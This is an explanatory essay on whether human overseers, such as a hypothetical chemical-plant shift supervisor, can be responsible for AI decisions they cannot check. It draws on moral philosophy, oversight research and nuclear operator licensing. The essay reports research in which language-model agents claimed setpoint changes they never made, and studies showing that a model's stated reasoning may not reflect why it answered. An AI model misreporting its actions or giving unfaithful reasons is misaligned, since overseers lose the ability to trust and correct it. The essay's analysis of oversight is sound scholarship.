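# Can people be responsible for AI decisions they cannot check?

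## What it means to hold an overseer responsible

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person, the overseer, to supervise an AI system and to approve, correct or stop what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the law classes as high-risk, and employers and AI companies often arrange it voluntarily. The overseer commonly becomes responsible for the result as well, even with no means of confirming why the system reached its answer. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers dispute whether anyone in that position can be responsible in any sense beyond being the first to be blamed. An older standard for comparison comes from nuclear and chemical plants, where regulators examine the operators who run the controls and inquiries have judged operators after accidents.

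### The shift supervisor

In a hypothetical solvent plant that runs around the clock, automatic controllers hold temperatures, flows and levels at target values called setpoints. An AI system uses the plant's sensor readings to propose changes to the setpoints, each with a paragraph of reasons in fluent, confident English. The system is built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. The shift supervisor must approve each change before it takes effect, and the site procedure names her as the person responsible for every change she approves. She knows the plant, but she cannot confirm the system's reasons.

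One night she approves five proposals over six hours, and each looks sensible. The next morning a vessel downstream overfills, and hot vapour escapes and burns a maintenance technician.

Current research is close to this. In *OperAItor* (2026), language-model agents manage faults in a simulated acetone plant, where they cut the number of fault scenarios that stopped the plant from 18 to between five and eight. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let such agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant at a Korean research institute. Security agencies have begun to advise industrial sites on the practice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, is the fullest advice so far. These agencies say that "humans are responsible for functional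 safety", meaning physical safety in the plant. They also warn that language models are often opaque and almost certainly should not make safety decisions, and they advise sites to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A company that follows this advice will probably have a human supervisor.

### Five senses of "responsible"

The plant manager, the technician's lawyer and the supervisor's colleagues may all ask whether the supervisor was responsible, but mean different things by "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to AI systems.

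In the least demanding sense, people are responsible for an outcome if they caused it. Porter and colleagues count someone as a cause if their conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The supervisor's clicks meet this test, as does the technician's decision to walk past the vessel, though nobody would blame him for it.

Having a task is a forward-looking kind of responsibility. The supervisor had the job of screening proposals from the day the procedure took effect, whether or not anything ever went wrong. Porter and colleagues ask whether any such job is clearly described, suits the context, and is achievable with the support available, and whether it conflicts with the person's other duties. If the supervisor also has to meet a production target, that target may conflict with her screening.

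Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), which calls this "answerability", gives the example of a car owner who comes home to find the car badly damaged and a driver who admits to hitting it. The owner should not blame the driver straight away, but can expect an explanation, and can criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off. The driver may have swerved to avoid a child, or the steering may have failed, in which case the owner may want to know when the driver last had it checked. The supervisor owes the manager and the technician the same sort of explanation. If she answers that the system's reasons sounded right, whether that excuses her depends on what else she could have looked at.

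Blameworthiness means deserving blame because one could have known and done better. Porter and colleagues call this "moral accountability", using "accountability" in a different sense from this report. If a trend on the supervisor's second screen showed the vessel filling for two hours and she never glanced at it, she is blameworthy. If no instrument showed it and she had no other reason for suspicion, she is not blameworthy, although she helped to cause the accident, had the task of preventing it and still has to explain herself.

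Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and a person may be liable without being blameworthy. A negligence claim requires a breach of a duty of care, but other rules require no fault at all. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* cites the English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit with no way of knowing about the pollution. The article condemns such convictions as unjust, though they appeal in practice because prosecutors have less to prove. If the solvent had reached a river, someone might have been convicted even though nobody at the plant deserved blame.

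A site procedure can give someone a task and a duty to explain, and a statute can create liability. Neither can make a person blameworthy just by naming her, because blame depends on what she could have known and done at the time.

### The four conditions

What the supervisor could have known and done depends on authority, information, time and competence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) has an overlapping list of requirements: causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The supervisor here is sober, rested and well-meaning, so self-control and intentions are not in question. The paper treats training and time pressure as factors that make its requirements easier or harder to meet. Listing competence and time as separate conditions is practical because an employer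 can supply them and an inspector can measure them.

**Authority** is the power to refuse, change or stop an action, in practice as well as on paper, without being punished for using it. The supervisor might see that a proposal is wrong and have an hour to act and every reading she needs. But when she clicks "reject", the software forwards the proposal to a day manager who approves everything. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of option a pseudo-option, and another of their examples is a stop button that does not work. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. On their account, a refusal that takes effect but loses the supervisor her next promotion would arguably be a real option. The definition here is stricter, because an employer that penalises refusals can hardly claim to have given her the power to refuse.

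**Information** is access to what an overseer needs to tell a sound action from an unsound one before it takes effect. Suppose the supervisor's refusals are now binding, and she has her hour and twenty years' experience, but her display omits the level in the downstream vessel. She sees only the proposal, the paragraph of reasons and a few readings from the reactor. One missing figure can matter a great deal, for machines as well as people. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), an AI model supervised a simulated plant from a written summary of its state. When the summary gave the product target and the measured product but not the difference between them, the model ended one scenario 13.6 percentage points off target. When the summary included the difference, the error fell to 0.2 points.

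**Time** means having long enough to notice, judge and act before the harm occurs, with a margin for error. Suppose the supervisor now has the missing reading and all else is the same, except that each proposal expires after ninety seconds and a proper check takes twenty minutes. She can look at all the information but doesn't have time to weigh it. The CISA guidance warns of a version of this in which AI adjusts the controls directly and a problem escalates before operators are aware of it.

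**Competence** is the tested and maintained ability to oversee a particular system. This time the supervisor has the power to refuse, a full display and a quiet hour. But she transferred from the packaging line last month, and nobody has shown her how this AI system tends to fail. She can see the level trend but doesn't understand what it means. An experienced supervisor can also lose competence after two years in which the system proposed every change and she worked out none herself. The CISA guidance lists this loss of manual skill among the risks of AI in plants, along with staff misreading its outputs.

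### What the supervisor may be unable to verify

Suppose the first proposal of the night was to cut the feed by a tenth, and the reason given was that the raw material had changed composition and pressure would otherwise build up. The supervisor might want to verify that the output is right, meaning that cutting the feed is safe. She might want to verify that the stated reasoning is sound, meaning that the composition has changed and the cut would prevent the pressure from building up. Or she might want to verify that the stated reasoning actually produced the output, a property researchers call faithfulness.

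A correct output is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Alhazmi ran his main model through 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours, and it never let the plant reach an emergency shutdown. Its first diagnosis of the fault was correct in only 10 of those episodes, and its final diagnosis in 26. A simple table of alarm rules also avoided every shutdown, with a correct final diagnosis in three episodes. Some remedies work against many different faults, so an action can succeed even when the explanation given for it is false. An overseer would be wrong to treat a long period without shutdowns as proof that the explanations were good.

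Even a careful person can find the output hard to check. Three of Alhazmi's 156 episodes, across four configurations, ended in an emergency shutdown. In one, a model made five changes in under six hours to a plant that would have settled if left alone. Every change had passed an automatic screen, but the screen tested each change separately and covered at most the next six hours. Together the changes drained a vessel to its shutdown level about seven hours after the last one. The supervisor faces the same difficulty if her software shows her one proposal at a time to approve or reject.

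Stated reasoning can also be wrong about simple facts. In at least four of the 14 live runs by Joo and Kim, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. One agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes while its messages described five changes, four of them with confirming readings. A supervisor with access to the command log could catch this kind of error.

No comparable log shows whether reasoning is faithful. GLM-5.2, one of the language models that Joo and Kim tested, is a neural network, an enormous calculation with about 750 billion adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the outputs score well, and no engineer writes down a rule like "if pressure rises, cut the feed". To produce a proposal, the computer turns the sensor readings into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Someone with full access to the machine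 could record every intermediate result, but nobody can yet reliably translate such a record, for a model of this size, into reasons that a plant engineer would recognise.

The same calculation produces the paragraph of reasons, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the paragraph accurately describes the arithmetic that led to the proposal. Many models write their reasoning before their answer, so the answer can depend on the reasoning, but the original question also feeds directly into the calculation of the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a route from question through reasoning to answer from a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning. The text can look equally plausible in both cases. Experiments have detected the shortcut. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added a suggested wrong answer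 to a question, or reordered the options, and shifted the model's answers without any corresponding change in the written reasoning.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how well the text of a reasoning step indicates its effect on the answer. They cut off a model's written reasoning after each step, had the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps both raised the possibility of an error in almost the same words, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to about 94%. Other AI models, given only the text, were poor at identifying the steps that mattered. The study used small models and mathematical problems, so the figures may not carry over to a plant. Still, researchers can learn something about faithfulness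 from this kind of experiment, but it takes thousands of runs to test one piece of reasoning, so a supervisor on a night shift could not use it. *Position* (2026) proposes training models towards faithful reasoning and acknowledges that current models do not guarantee it.

The more the supervisor relies on the AI's explanation, the more it matters whether the explanation gives the real reason for the proposal. If she can confirm by other means that the feed cut is safe, she doesn't need to know that night why the AI proposed it. But if she has only the explanation, she is approving the cut based on text that may have had nothing to do with why the AI proposed it.

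### When an assignment is real

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. The technician's burns would be one if neither the supervisor nor anybody at the company or its AI supplier could have foreseen what the five changes would do together.

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) took the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Elish used nuclear and aviation accidents to argue that this person protects the technological system.

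An organisation with a responsibility gap may be tempted to fill it with a crumple zone by naming someone in a procedure to take the blame. This report therefore treats an assignment of responsibility as real to the extent that the overseer has authority, information, time and competence. Otherwise, the assignment relocates blame. Sterz and colleagues also treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. But more of one condition does not make up for the lack of another, since extra time will not help a supervisor read a gauge that is missing from her display.

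The test also doesn't decide in advance who is to blame. Even when all four conditions are met, a supervisor can approve proposals carelessly, and then she deserves the blame. When a condition is missing, somebody usually had the power to supply it. For example, a manager chose the ninety-second limit, and an engineer left the vessel level off the screen. Porter and colleagues warn that singling out the nearest person can hide decisions like these, whose makers may deserve as much blame or more.

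## Philosophical arguments about responsibility without understanding

### Control and knowledge

The four conditions restate, in workplace terms, two requirements that philosophers have long placed on blame. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act involuntary if it is done under compulsion or through ignorance, and says that such acts receive pardon and sometimes pity. An act is compelled, in his strict sense, when its cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone away. Ignorance of the particular circumstances, such as what one is doing, with what instrument and to what effect, can excuse an act, but ignorance of right and wrong cannot. A man who gives another a drink to save him, and kills him with it, is excused if he later regrets it. The supervisor who approved five sensible-looking proposals, and heard about the technician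 the next morning, is in much the same position as the man who gave the drink.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that philosophers usually regard two conditions, control and knowledge, as each necessary and together sufficient for praise or blame. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of control in 1998, which *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises and extends to machines. On this account a person needs "guidance control", which has two parts. First, the process by which she decides must be responsive to reasons, meaning that it lets her recognise strong reasons to act or hold back, and act on them, across a fairly wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who knows that he should go out and help someone in the street,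 but can't bring himself to do it, lacks this. Second, the process must be her own, meaning that she understands that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin toss as her way of deciding, so she can't shift the blame for the result to the coin.

The authority requirement comes from the control condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, Kurt takes John's lunch, and blaming him no longer seems appropriate if he had no alternative. Similarly, the supervisor whose manager approves everything she rejects has no way to keep the vessel from filling. If she doesn't know that her rejections have no effect and approves all five proposals without reading them, she can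 still deserve blame for her carelessness on Fischer and Ravizza's approach, which looks at how a person actually decided and not at whether she could have changed the result. But it would be odd to blame her for the burns as well, since even the most careful supervisor could not have prevented them. An overseer without authority is therefore not responsible for the outcome, though she may still be to blame for how she made her decision.

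The other three conditions come from the knowledge condition. Philosophers have proposed four things a person must be aware of to deserve blame: what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives. The supervisor knew that she was approving a cut in the feed and that she could have rejected it. She did not know that the five changes together would fill a vessel. Some philosophers would require her to have foreseen that kind of event, while others would require only that she believed somebody might get hurt. The second view is demanding for people who run chemical plants, because almost all of them believe this almost all the time.

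Lack of awareness doesn't always excuse a person from blame. In a case from the philosopher George Sher, a mother called Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school keeps her there for hours, she forgets the dog, and she finds it unconscious. She had no ill will towards the dog and made no obvious earlier mistake, yet she seems to deserve blame. Philosophers who call themselves capacitarians argue that this is because she should and could have remembered. In their view, what a person could have been aware of depends on the evidence available to her, her opportunity to process it and her cognitive capacities. For someone overseeing an AI, these correspond to the information, time and competence they have to check its decisions.

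Capacitarianism is controversial because some philosophers think evidence, opportunity and capacity are not enough for blame. They would excuse a supervisor who had all three and still failed to notice the level, so long as she never knowingly did wrong. But few would blame a person for missing something that she had no evidence of, no time to consider or no ability to recognise, unless the lack was itself her fault.

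### The responsibility gap

If blame requires control and knowledge, some harms may leave nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave that problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
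2. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, by specifying how the machine will behave.
3. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on its training and experience, so the manufacturer cannot specify it in advance.
4. Often nobody can supervise such a machine either, because it has more information than its user or works too fast and with too many variables.
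5. Therefore some of the machine's actions are ones over which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

A candle illustrates the second premise. If someone burns down his house with a candle that behaved normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias illustrates the third with an imagined lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale.

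Much of the third premise concerns machines that go on learning in use. A language model's adjustable numbers usually stay fixed once a plant has installed it, so its developer can test the same model that the plant will run. But Matthias's second reason still applies. Engineers cannot read off what a neural network has stored and have to infer it by testing. He also denies that statistics can close the gap. In his example, the fact that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors. Responsibility does not require such a guarantee. A surgeon who knows that 3% of patients suffer a complication can't predict which ones, but is still responsible for the decision to operate.

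The fourth premise matters most for overseers, and Matthias includes the controlling computer of a nuclear power plant among the machines that no human can control in real time. He considers the obvious remedy, review by a human expert, only in a footnote about a machine for diagnosing lung cancer. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the machine is meant for places that have no expert. The solvent plant has an expert. Her ability to supervise the system depends largely on the ninety-second limit and the missing level reading, and the company could change both. If there is a responsibility gap in her case, the company partly created it.

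Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for a similar gap in war and adds the premise that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is not responsible either, having ordered the mission but not controlled the machine's choice. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment is possible, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because it is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the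 blame.

Much of Sparrow's argument depends on what "autonomous" means. He grants that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where whoever decides to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The officer escapes responsibility only if the machine really chooses its own targets. An AI system that proposes setpoints seems closer to the artillery. If so, responsibility for its unpredictability falls first on those who decided to install it, and only then on the supervisor.

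Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve each attack will avoid the problem for a while, until combat becomes so fast that waiting for a human is a disadvantage. But he sees a version of the problem even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may rely on a display in which an AI system has labeled nearby aircraft as friendly or enemy. If the display is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it is not clear that the pilot is responsible. The same doubt applies to the supervisor with her paragraph of reasons.

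### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such gaps can occur and ask how to design systems that avoid them. They propose a theory of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Having a human "in the loop" is not enough for such control, since that person may only press a button when a light comes on. They treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide, and adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements to that whole process.

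The first requirement, tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. For example, a program that distinguishes wolves from huskies may label every photograph in a set correctly by detecting snow in the background. Because it tracks snow, it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

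Tracking at the solvent plant depends on whether the setpoints would have been different if the downstream vessel had been nearly full. Because tracking applies to people and machines together, the plant could meet this condition even if the AI system ignored the vessel, provided that the supervisor saw its level and her rejections took effect. She would not need to know why the AI system proposed anything. But if neither she nor the AI system has access to the level, the same changes go through whether the vessel is empty or full, and tracking fails. A year of uneventful nights would not prove that tracking holds, just as a year of correctly labelling huskies photographed without snow would not prove that the program can recognise a wolf.

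The second requirement, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may fairly react to them because of those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail in an army. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The solvent plant may have the same problem. The supervisor knows that others will hold her responsible, because the procedure names her, but she doesn't know how the system tends to fail. An engineer at the developer knows how it fails but believes that catching the failures is the supervisor's job.

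If that engineer came to see herself as responsible for the failures, the plant would satisfy the tracing condition even though the supervisor understood no more than before. The condition requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, so meeting it doesn't justify naming anyone else. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) adds that the responsibility an organisation assigns to people should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the company has either named the wrong person or given the person it named too little ability or authority.

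### Effective oversight as moral responsibility

Sterz and colleagues ask what an individual overseer needs in order to reduce risk, which they take to be the main purpose of oversight. Their four conditions do not match the ones used here one to one.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Nearest of the four conditions here |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a difference to the system or its effects | Authority |
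| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk | Information, with part of competence |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through | Part of competence |
| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks, with suitable regard for everyone affected | None |

An overseer has epistemic access if she knows enough to do the job, even if she is unsure or ignorant about parts of the situation. Self-control requires the ability to stay attentive as well as sobriety. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Under the scheme used here, nobody is competent to do that job as it stands, however good their training. An overseer of a university admissions system who overrides it to exclude people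 of colour lacks fitting intentions, because she has all the power and knowledge required but uses them to create the risk.

Their list deliberately omits competence, which they take to consist of knowing what to do and being able to do it, because the other conditions already cover both. It also omits time, because a lack of time causes problems by undermining the other conditions. An overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough about it, and one with a split second to override may be unable to press the button, and so lack causal power. This is logically neat, but an inspector could easily misapply it. With a ninety-second limit, the supervisor may have every reading on her screen and a reject button that works, so an inspector checking for knowledge and power could find both conditions met without measuring how long a check takes.

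People can also have different kinds of causal power over a machine's decisions. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish "trivial monitoring", in which a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, from arrangements in which the person makes one real choice at the end or many along the way. Approving or rejecting setpoints is trivial monitoring. They warn that people in this role may be especially prone to fatigue, automation bias (accepting a machine's output instead of checking it themselves) and lack of courage to call a halt. In a running plant, rejecting a change is also not always safe. If the pressure really was building up, refusing to cut the feed could have caused a different accident.

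For Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible. They therefore claim that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that a well-meaning overseer who was in no position to reduce a risk was not morally responsible for it. A company cannot argue that its oversight was bound to fail and also blame such an overseer for the failure.

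The equation has a weakness. Suppose the supervisor had slept through her training. She would then have lacked epistemic access on the night, so by the equation she would not be to blame, though her colleagues would surely blame her. To get the right answer, one has to also apply the equation to the day of the training.

### When ignorance is the overseer's own fault

An employer could make the same argument against a supervisor who stayed awake. The employer would say that she accepted a role in which she would approve changes without being able to confirm the reasons for them, so her ignorance on the night was her own doing. Aristotle lends this some support when he notes that lawmakers punish people for ignorance they brought on themselves, and double the penalty when the offender was drunk, because he had the power not to get drunk. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, and Santoni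 de Sio and van den Hoven named their second condition after it. For example, a drunk driver who has lost control of the car is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew that he would drive.

Van den Hoven has applied the idea to pilots, who ought to check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they should. If a pilot could have checked but didn't, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible because of the earlier omission.

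The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that leads to one's own later ignorance a "benighting act". Blame for such an act carries over to what follows only if the person had control over the act, it caused her ignorance, it was wrong, and she deserves blame for it. Skipping the training or throwing away the manual unread fits these conditions, but accepting the role fits them badly. The supervisor didn't know the level because an engineer left it off her screen, and anyone else in the role would have been just as ignorant. Accepting was also not obviously wrong if somebody had to screen the proposals and she knew the plant best.

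It is also doubtful how much she could have foreseen when she accepted. Manuel Vargas has argued that many apparently good examples of tracing fail because the person did not meet the knowledge condition at the earlier time either. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that the problem is much less serious once the knowledge condition is examined closely. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen draw the more radical conclusion that most ordinary blame for ignorance is unjustified. They argue that ignorance is blameworthy only because of an earlier blameworthy act, which also required awareness. Blame must therefore be traced back to something the person knew to be wrong when she did it, and few mistakes begin that way.

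Most philosophers think something must be wrong with this argument. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, blames an overly restrictive idea of control and proposes a capacitarian one instead. On a capacitarian view, ignorance can be blameworthy in itself if the person was capable of knowing better and faced no significant obstacle, such as the ninety-second limit in this case.

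The employer has a better argument, which doesn't depend on tracing. On the night itself, the supervisor knew she could not tell whether the proposals were safe. Guerrero, another participant in the debate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can deserve blame for going ahead, even if she is not at fault for being unsure, because uncertainty about serious harm calls for restraint. That seems right. If the supervisor could safely reject any proposal she couldn't check, with no disadvantage to herself, and approved it anyway, she deserves some blame. Her having accepted the role adds little to this blame, but it does establish that she had the task and owes an explanation of how she did it.

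The plant manager might instead have told her to take the role or lose her job. Aristotle says that throwing goods overboard to save a ship in a storm is a mixed act, but more like a voluntary act than an involuntary one, because people choose to do it. He thinks they earn praise, pardon or blame depending on what they gave up and what they gained. He allows pardon for people who give in to pressure that no one could withstand, but says some acts are so terrible that one should die rather than do them.

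Most people can get through losing a job, though with some hardship, so accepting the role is still the supervisor's own act. If she had good reason to think that a particular proposal would maim someone, fear of being fired would not excuse her for approving it. But when the danger is slight and vague, a reasonable person with rent to pay might well accept the role, and it is hard to see what the supervisor would deserve blame for if she did the same.

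Some of the blame may belong to the manager in any case. In one example, a captain tells Jim to pick one prisoner to be executed and threatens to kill them all if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death goes back to the captain, who created the choice. The manager's ultimatum is far less brutal but has the same structure. If he also threatens to dismiss the supervisor for rejecting proposals, she lacks authority in the sense used here. The employer's better argument then fails too, except where she knew of a grave danger. She would still owe the technician an account of what she checked, what she couldn't check and whom she told.

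### Relying on experts and instruments

It is normal to depend on things one cannot check. Patients take tablets they couldn't analyse, and plant operators act on readings from pressure gauges they have never opened. Aristotle remarks that people ask others to help them deliberate on important questions because they distrust their own judgement. If people remain responsible for what they do on a doctor's advice, an overseer might remain responsible for what she does on an AI system's advice.

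Even Matthias gives this argument some support, observing in a note that nobody can look into another person's head either. People instead judge each other through introductions, examinations and psychological tests, much as engineers probe a neural network with test patterns. In this respect, a human expert is also a kind of black box. The argument is right that an overseer can rely on a system responsibly without understanding how it works, and evidence from tested results may give her grounds for doing so.

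However, reliance also moves responsibility. A pilot depends on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that if one of them fails in their duty and the pilot is not at fault, responsibility for the accident may lie with that person or with the designers, rather than with the pilot. Reasonable reliance therefore excuses the person who relies. A patient who follows a doctor's bad advice can blame the doctor. An AI system can't take the blame, so any blame must fall on the people who built, tested and installed it. If none of them could have known better, nobody is responsible, which is the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

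Relying on a system is also different from overseeing it. In aircraft with collision-avoidance systems, pilots defer to the system by default in split-second emergencies. They may override it in some situations, such as when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding it. This keeps the pilot's task limited and manageable. The supervisor's procedure has no such limits. It makes her responsible for every change she approves, and so for catching any error in the system she has to rely on. We don't expect patients to catch their pharmacist's mistakes. If the supervisor can only trust the AI system, her approval provides no protection against its errors.

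The comparison with experts thus supports the view that people should explain why they relied on something, and that they can be blamed if relying on it was unreasonable, as when an operator keeps using a gauge with a known fault. A threat to the supervisor's job makes little difference if her trust is reasonable, because a well-calibrated gauge is just as reliable whether or not she fears dismissal. The threat matters more if she has begun to doubt the AI system and the manager orders her to keep following it, because the decision to rely on it is then mainly his.

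### Denials that there is a gap

Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can already settle who is responsible for what such weapons do. Sparrow considers the programmers, the officer and the machine one at a time and finds that none can justly bear the responsibility, which leaves open whether several people could each bear part of it.

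A plant also has a chain of command, which includes the people who chose the AI system, set the time limit and decided which readings appear on the supervisor's screen. In many cases, probably most, some of those people could have known and done better, so there is no gap in blame.

But being in charge of a system doesn't mean understanding it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a proposal by Roorda, who holds that commanders can keep autonomous weapons under control by following NATO's targeting procedures. They doubt that present procedures are enough, and cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. The list includes how accurate the weapon is, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software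 and how well its human monitors are trained. Officially requiring a general to consider all this does not make the general able to do it. Similarly, a site director who signs a risk assessment for an AI system takes on a task and a duty to explain, but doesn't understand the system any better as a result.

Institutions also have ways of dealing with accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of an operator on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole. Society blames nobody and shares the cost through means such as taxes and insurance. A compensation scheme could pay the burned technician in the same way, without finding anyone at fault. This would fill a gap in liability but not any gap in blame, and leaving that gap may be better than blaming someone unfairly. But the technician is also entitled to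 an explanation, which compensation does not provide. Sparrow similarly argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons.

These arguments do not rely on the supervisor's consent, so they do not depend on whether she could have refused the role without losing her job. The threat of dismissal may even help an investigator, since whoever could dismiss her for refusing probably had more control over the arrangement than she did.

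### Taking responsibility without being at fault

A person can also volunteer to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what autonomous machines do, and call this "blank check" responsibility. Similarly, outside war, a minister may resign over a departmental mistake she knew nothing about, and a parent may pay for a window their child broke.

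People who promise to take responsibility for an AI's decision accept a duty to answer for what happened, and often a liability to pay for it. The promise doesn't make them blameworthy, because it doesn't change what they could have known or done at the time. Treating it as an admission of guilt would repeat the injustice Sparrow feared for the commanding officer, who might be punished for actions he didn't control.

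This argument depends entirely on the overseer's acceptance of responsibility, so a threat to her job weakens it more than the other arguments. A chief executive who volunteers, has the power to withdraw the AI system and is paid partly for the risk can sincerely accept responsibility for whatever the system decides. The shift supervisor doesn't have that power or pay, and if she signs to avoid dismissal, she hasn't volunteered. She may still be legally liable, but the company can't claim that she freely took on the responsibility.

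## How nuclear and process plants qualify their operators

Reactor operators, somewhat like the shift supervisor, answer personally for machinery that they did not build and can see only through instruments. In the United States, however, each operator needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To get one, an applicant normally has to pass tests on the plant he or she will run.

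*Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (eCFR, 2026), in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, provides for two kinds of licence. An operator may manipulate the controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away). A senior operator may also direct the work of other operators.

The NRC is revising these rules. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation. The overhaul would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version. Part 53, a separate set of rules for new reactors, became final in March 2026.

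### Testing competence

Most of Part 55 concerns competence. The written examination for operators samples 14 topics, from the physics of the chain reaction to the disposal of radioactive waste. One topic is the plant's control and safety systems, including their signals, their automatic and manual features and the ways they can fail. Another is how the plant behaves when temperature, pressure or load changes, and why. Senior operators are tested on seven more, such as the basis for each operating limit and how to choose the right procedure for the plant's condition. The questions draw partly on the plant's own safety analysis, manuals and reports of past incidents.

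The operating test combines a walk through the plant with exercises on a simulator, or on the plant itself if the NRC agrees. It covers a sample from a list of 13 tasks. Applicants may have to respond to alarms, explain what an instrument reading means, control the plant in an emergency, or show that they can work as part of a control-room team.

Trainees must also have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power, either on the real plant or on a suitable simulator. The simulator exercises come from a list that includes starting up the reactor, changing its power by at least 10% under manual control, and dealing with a malfunction in an automatic system that affects reactivity. The malfunction exercise is probably the closest thing in Part 55 to overseeing an AI system, since the operator has to cope when the automation is wrong. Five manipulations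 are not many, and Part 55 gives no reason for the number, but the requirement does exclude people who have only read about the job.

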